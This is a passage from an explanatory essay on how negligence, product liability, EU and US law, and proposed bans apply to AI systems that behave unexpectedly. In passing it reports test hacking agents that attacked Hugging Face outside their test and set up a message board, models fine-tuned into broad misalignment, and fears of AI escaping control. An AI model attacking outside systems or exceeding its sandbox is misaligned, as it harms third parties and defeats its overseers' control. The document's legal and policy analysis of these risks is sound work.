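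Limiting what a system can do can reduce the harm from surprises without making them rarer. Many of the surprises that researchers have studied occurred in small models, some of which learned an ungrammatical rule for forming questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced broadly misaligned behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, less than a three-hundredth of GPT-3's size. A model that small could do little damage, but its size would not have helped its developers foresee the change.

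Limiting a system's abilities can also cause unexpected failures. A model that lacks knowledge of virology may confidently give a nurse a wrong answer, and a classifier may block a chemistry teacher's harmless question. These failures are unintended results of how a filter or an unlearning method happened to separate one subject from another, and developers mostly discover them by testing.

A stronger model is sometimes easier to predict than a weaker one. Anyone who knows arithmetic can predict the answers of a model that always adds correctly. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 8% of three-digit sums right, and someone had to run it to find out which ones, and what it would answer to the others.

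## What developers can reasonably be required to do

A developer who cannot foresee everything a model will do can still choose how much care to take with it. Courts often judge people who created a risk without knowing exactly what would result. They ask whether a reasonable person would have taken some further precaution, and the answer depends partly on what the precaution would have cost.

### How courts weigh a precaution

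A judge put this comparison into a formula in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). According to Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a summary for law students, a barge lay at a pier in January 1944 while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore. A tug crew accidentally set it adrift, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if

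B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula, but he concluded that the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it makes sense to compare the burden of a precaution (B) with how much it reduces expected harm.

US courts make a similar comparison when someone claims that a product's design is defective. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the law in a "Restatement" adopted in 1997. Its rule, quoted in vLex's *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design*, requires claimants to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks. Henderson and Twerski, who helped to draft the rule, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* and note that it covers most but not all design cases.

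California divides the burden of proof differently. Under the state's standard jury instructions, which Ketan Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the claimant has to show that the design caused harm. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the jury considers whether a safer design was feasible, its cost and its disadvantages. If nobody knows how likely the harm was, the maker will tend to lose in California, whereas the claimant will tend to lose under the Restatement.

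### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company sells a trained email agent to 500,000 customers. Each year there is a 4% chance that the agent will do something nobody planned, such as deleting archives across many accounts, and cause $500 million of damage. The expected harm is 0.04 × $500 million, or $20 million a year.

The company could replace the trained model with a program whose rules engineers wrote and verified. This would cut the chance of the accident to 1%, preventing $15 million of expected harm a year, and would add $8 million a year in engineering costs. Since the added cost is less than the harm prevented, the company is negligent if it keeps selling the trained agent.

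But the rule-based program can only sort mail and send standard replies. If the average customer loses $60 a year in usefulness, the total loss is $30 million. That raises the burden to $38 million, so it is reasonable to keep the trained agent.

The company has other options. It could keep the trained model and remove its command for deleting messages. Suppose this costs $1 million in engineering and $6 per customer in usefulness, and halves the chance of the accident:

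| Alternative | Engineering cost | Usefulness lost | Total burden | Expected harm prevented | Reasonable to require? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $8 million | $30 million | $38 million | $15 million | No |
| Trained agent that cannot delete | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million | $10 million | Yes |

A court could therefore reject the claim that the company should have used a fully specified system and still find it negligent for giving the agent a dangerous command.

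The result also depends on P. If the trained agent's chance of causing the accident were 10%, the rule-based program would prevent $45 million of expected harm, and the company would have to use it. Experience would not quickly show which figure was right, because an agent with a 4% annual risk has an 88% chance of three years without an accident, and one with a 10% risk has a 73% chance. Expert witnesses would disagree about P, which is hardest to estimate for behaviour that nobody has thought of.

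### Whether a weaker model is an alternative design

The company might object that the rule-based program is a different product rather than a safer version of the same one. Courts have faced this objection with older technology. In 1987 Honda argued before Colorado's Supreme Court that motorcycles are inherently dangerous and no one can make them perfectly safe in a crash. The court saw no good reason to excuse a maker from adding affordable protection for riders' legs, which would not have turned the motorcycle into a different product.

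In 1974, by contrast, a federal appeals court refused to compare a Volkswagen van with an ordinary car. The van's flat front gave its passengers less protection in a collision, but it made room for more people and cargo, which was why people bought vans.

Courts have disagreed about whether an alternative cigarette design must be acceptable to smokers to count as reasonable. New York's highest court rejected a claim in 2008 because the claimants had not shown that smokers would accept cigarettes with much less tar and nicotine. Five years later, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a jury to treat a cigarette with too little nicotine to cause addiction as a reasonable alternative. It did not think addicted smokers' preferences should decide the question.

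If a developer removes an email agent's delete command, customers still have an email agent. Replacing a general model with one that only translates is closer to giving them a different product. Filtering virology out of a model's training data falls between these cases, because most customers would never notice, but a virologist would lose the product she wanted.

A hospital that uses a general agent only to book appointments would lose little by buying a booking program instead, even if the agent's developer could not reasonably have sold only booking programs. A rule about alternative designs might therefore require more of the companies that choose where to use a model than of the company that trained it.

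Courts haven't settled whether these rules apply to AI at all. Ramakrishnan reports that a Florida court, the first in the US to rule on the question in a major chatbot case, treated the chatbot as a product, but that no state court has clearly decided whether software in general is a product. He also thinks the idea of an alternative design can mislead juries, because developers find a model's parameters through training rather than designing them. If a developer released a model after too little testing, the complaint is really about the testing rather than the model's design.

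### Harm that nobody foresaw

Negligence covers foreseeable risks, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a developer may be liable even for behaviour that surprised everyone. In a British case from 1963, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole, and it exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion but still held the workmen's employer liable, because a paraffin lamp is an obvious burn hazard. By the same reasoning, a company that tests hacking agents need only foresee that they might attack someone outside the test, not that they will set up a message board.

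A 2025 California law, AB 316, also bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

Negligence is also hard to prove. A victim usually cannot tell whether a developer skipped a test, and most of the people who could explain this to a jury work for AI companies or used to. For such cases, Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine, which would allow a jury to find a developer negligent solely because its model did something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The doctrine suits unanticipated behaviour well because the victim would have to show only what the model did, not why.

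Some scholars would go further and hold developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, who would treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as the law treats blasting with explosives, and Gabriel Weil, who would add punitive damages. The case for strict liability is strongest when nobody can name a precaution that would have helped. The developer chose to release a system it could not fully predict, and the victim had no say. An English judge made a similar argument in an 1880 case about a dangerous machine, reasoning that if the profits from using it could not cover the damage it did, the public was better off without it.

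Ramakrishnan replies that a developer receives only part of the benefit from a general-purpose technology. This can distort the email company's choices. Suppose its prices capture only a fifth of the $30 million in usefulness. Switching to the rule-based program would then cost it $6 million in revenue and $8 million in engineering, or $14 million in total. Under strict liability, it would switch, because it would save $15 million in damages. But its customers would lose another $24 million, bringing the total cost to $38 million, far more than the harm prevented. Under a negligence rule, the company could keep the trained agent as long as it removed the delete command.

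Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would solve this with subsidies for activities that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general grant would not affect which system a company sells. If the email company received $20 million whichever system it sold, it would still save $1 million by switching. The subsidy would have to reward a particular ability, such as drafting replies, and few legislatures could do that for every use of a general model.

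A negligence rule preserves more of the benefits than strict liability does, but it leaves some victims to bear the losses from accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability might be justified for a narrow class of egregious behaviour, where it would discourage few useful abilities.

### When the damage exceeds the developer's wealth

Liability gives a developer little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm. Even under strict liability, however, the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the precaution saves it only 0.5% of that, or $250 million.

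Negligence gives developers a somewhat stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. If the precaution is all that reasonable care requires, a developer that takes it owes nothing after an accident. It avoids the whole 1% chance of losing $50 billion, which is worth $500 million. A precaution that costs $400 million would pay for itself under negligence but not under strict liability. One that costs $1 billion would not pay for itself under either rule, although it would be well worth it for everyone else.

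Ramakrishnan also points out that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage developers from investigating their models' risks, because victims may later use the findings against them. This problem is especially serious for unanticipated behaviour, since such research would make surprises less common. He suggests higher damages for developers that fail to look for harms or to hire independent investigators, and for those that omit a safety measure that a comparable company already uses. The last idea avoids much of the argument about alternative designs, because a competitor's practice shows that the measure is feasible. Ramakrishnan doubts that these changes would be enough, and thinks governments also need rules that apply before harm occurs.

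### Unexpected behaviour in EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets liability rules for products, including AI and other software, that makers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Makers must compensate people for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data caused by a defective product, and the claimant does not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

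Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider how a product is affected by any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its release. A spam filter that updates its table of words every night is a clear case. Many language models are less clear cases because their parameters stay fixed between updates. If such a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, it probably had that ability at release without anyone noticing. Article 7(2)(c) barely addresses this situation, but a court can still find the model defective for being less safe than the public may expect.

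The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) addresses unexpected behaviour most clearly in recital 32, one of the numbered paragraphs in the preamble that explain the law's purpose. According to that recital, makers who design a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" should still have to pay for the harm it causes, which appears to include harm from emergent behaviour. Recitals are not operative rules, however. Courts use them to interpret the directive's articles, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 1998 that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles.

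Under Article 11(1)(e), known as the development-risk defence, a maker is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a maker cannot rely on its own ignorance. The relevant period also includes the time when the product remains under the maker's control, which it does while the maker can still send updates. The developer of an online model would therefore have to keep up with new research for as long as it provides the service.

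The defence depends on whether people could have discovered the defect, whether or not they could have predicted it. This difference matters for weak emergence. Nobody could have derived the hostile answers of a model fine-tuned on insecure code from its parameters alone, but asking it a few questions unrelated to code could have revealed them. A developer might reply that before 2025 no one had a reason to ask. The directive does not settle whether a defect counts as discoverable if an existing test would have revealed it but nobody knew to run it.

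Courts will also have to decide how broadly to describe the defect. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a tiny crack. No inspection could have reliably found the crack, but the court rejected the development-risk defence under the previous directive because the risk of such cracks in glass bottles was well known. If judges treat AI the same way, the defence will rarely succeed, since developers know that large models can behave unexpectedly, but it could succeed quite often if judges focus on the particular behaviour.

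Member states may also withdraw the defence for certain types of product if the public interest justifies it. A country could do this for general-purpose AI, and its courts would no longer have to decide what was discoverable.

Other provisions reduce the advantage a maker might gain from building something nobody understands. Courts must presume a defect if the product caused harm through an obvious malfunction, or if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. They must also do so if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. A claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions, but it may be unable to explain its own model either.

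The European Union does not require the safest design. Under Article 7(3) of the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the existence of a narrower, more predictable model would not by itself prove that a general one was defective. The directive also compensates only natural persons, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not use it to recover losses from an attack like the one in July 2026.

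### A model bill that exempts single-task systems

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has proposed stricter rules for the US. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, is a draft bill that state legislatures can adopt. The bill would make a "frontier" model a product and its developer the manufacturer. It defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking and could cause death or other serious harm if it operated without meaningful human control.

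The bill addresses unexpected behavior more directly than the EU directive. An output that causes harm would count as the model's product even if no one had foreseen it, and a developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Following the best current practice would not necessarily protect a developer either.

A claimant would still have to show that the model was defective under the state's existing law, so developers would not be strictly liable for every accident. In many states, showing a defect means proposing a reasonable alternative design. The court would consider the developer's testing, its safeguards and whether a person could have stopped the model before it did the damage, not just whether it had a stop button.

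One item on the court's list is risk management that covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse, emergent capabilities, and downstream fine-tuning or modification". If "reasonably foreseeable" applies to the whole phrase, the developer has to prepare only for emergent capabilities that it could reasonably have expected. If it applies only to misuse, the developer has to prepare for all emergent capabilities, including those nobody has imagined. A legislature that adopted the bill would be wise to specify which meaning it intends.

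The exemptions roughly follow the distinction between specified and trained systems. Conventional software that follows predetermined rules is not an AI model under the bill. A trained model is also exempt if its makers designed it for one well-defined task in a constrained environment and it has no other use. AlphaFold would probably qualify. The bill would therefore give developers a financial reason to build narrower systems, but it would not forbid general ones.

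That incentive seems sensible, but the boundary may be hard to enforce. A company could describe "handling correspondence" as a single task, or connect fifty exempt systems into something that works like a general agent. If an exempt medical model misread a scan, ordinary liability law would still apply, because the bill adds to existing claims without replacing them.

Ramakrishnan's criticism of product liability applies here too, because the law in most states covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, and the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing. Ordinary negligence law covers such tests, and the bill would leave negligence claims intact.

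### Rules that apply before anything goes wrong

Regulation can require precautions before an accident, while liability law determines who pays afterward. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

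Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of those systems. They will also have to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can detect "unexpected performance". The Act is therefore written on the assumption that some surprises will happen, and it requires people to watch for them rather than requiring systems to be completely predictable.

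State laws in the US also do not require predictability. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both require large developers to report incidents and adopt safety frameworks, which are written plans for assessing and managing serious risks, according to Ramakrishnan. California's legislature also found that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks".

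Developers can meet duties like these because running a test or filing a report doesn't require knowing in advance what a model will do. For the same reason, a developer can meet all of them and still release a model with an ability nobody has noticed. Developers test for dangers that someone has already identified, and they file incident reports after something has gone wrong.

The EU's two laws reinforce each other. If a maker breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court must presume that the product was defective. Obeying the rules does not rule out liability, unless the rules themselves caused the defect. A developer that has done all the required tests therefore still has a reason to look for other dangers.

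### Proposals to prohibit unpredictable systems

Some campaigners think this is too weak for systems that might escape human control. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and require licences for other powerful AI. It would also ban building "unbounded" AI, meaning systems whose developers cannot reliably establish in advance what they will be unable to do. Before running a system, developers would have to justify their claim that it lacked certain dangerous abilities.

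Supporters point out that other engineers already work under similar rules. A company must establish whether a nuclear power station can melt down before opening it. The rule also requires much less than a complete specification. AlphaFold's developers, for example, could meet it without predicting any protein's shape themselves.

The developer of a large general model could not meet the rule today because forecasts of abilities before training are still unreliable. In practice, the rule would prohibit new models of this kind until forecasting improved or developers found another way to bound their abilities. ControlAI would accept that prohibition.

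Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different test in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which is whether a system combines high intelligence, broad generality and the autonomy to act without supervision. He is most worried about this combination and wants governments to prevent it while allowing powerful tools with only one or two of these properties. His proposals include strict liability for the most dangerous systems and limits on computation, which he suggests setting at about 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. A computer running at the second limit would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the first.

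Inspectors can check compliance with Aguirre's limits on computation without knowing which abilities a model has. But governments would have to keep lowering the limits to prevent the same abilities, because training methods are becoming more efficient.

Others want an international halt. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and place advanced chips under international monitoring. That limit is only about three times the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The argument for such a strict limit is that a single uncontrollable system might kill everyone, making it impossible to hold its developer liable afterwards.

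### Whether a prohibition would be reasonable

No developer could predict everything a general model will do, so a duty to do so is open to the common objection that the law should not demand the impossible. A prohibition is not, because a developer can always comply by not building the model. Regulators refuse to approve drugs that their makers cannot show to be safe and effective, and few people think this is unfair.

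The comparison with medicine also suggests what a workable licence might require. Regulators accept evidence from clinical trials without asking a company to derive a drug's effects from its chemistry, and they approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Some general AI models could qualify for a licence that required passing demanding tests and limiting what the system could access. No general model could meet a requirement to prove that it would never surprise anyone, and much ordinary software would fail it too.

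The possibility that rivals won't comply is a stronger objection to national bans than to national liability rules. If one country stops training large models and another continues, the first gives up the benefits but remains exposed to much of the danger. Supporters of a halt therefore want a treaty, and they hope inspectors could enforce it because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. A limit as low as 10²⁴ operations would be harder to enforce, because a hidden data centre could exceed it with far fewer chips.

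Prohibitions also give up benefits, and the Hand formula shows why people disagree so sharply about whether a prohibition is reasonable. Suppose a worldwide halt would cost $40 trillion in lost growth and medical progress, and count the death of all 8 billion people as a loss of $1 million each, or $8,000 trillion. The halt is then reasonable if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 40 / 8,000, or 0.5 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% should support a halt that removes even a fifth of it, while someone who thinks it is 0.05% should oppose even a halt that works perfectly. Neither can point to a record of past catastrophes to support their estimate, so the formula can't settle the disagreement.

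Ramakrishnan suggests comparing harms and benefits more narrowly. Even if fully autonomous agents do more harm than good, he writes, AI systems that help doctors with diagnosis probably do not. Restrictions can be narrowed in the same way. It may be reasonable to prohibit agents from operating unsupervised inside a power grid but unreasonable to prohibit the underlying model.

Another objection is that regulators cannot measure emergence. A law against "emergent properties" in the broadest sense would ban aircraft and calculators. If the law instead prohibited behaviour that developers had not foreseen, compliance would depend on what they had expected, and they could protect themselves by publishing a huge list of everything a model might do. The European Union anticipated a similar tactic with ordinary products and wrote in recital 31 of its product liability directive that makers cannot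 avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Greg Casar's proposed ban on AI that people cannot control would have the same problem unless the law also gave inspectors a way to test for control.

Inspectors can check more concrete things, such as how much computation a training run used, which commands an agent has, whether it can connect to the internet and how quickly a person can stop it. Rules about these do not require anyone to predict a model's behaviour. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a regulator could have required OpenAI to show that its hacking agents could not communicate with one another or reach outside computers. OpenAI already intended to keep the agents apart, so most of the extra burden would have been checking that it had succeeded.
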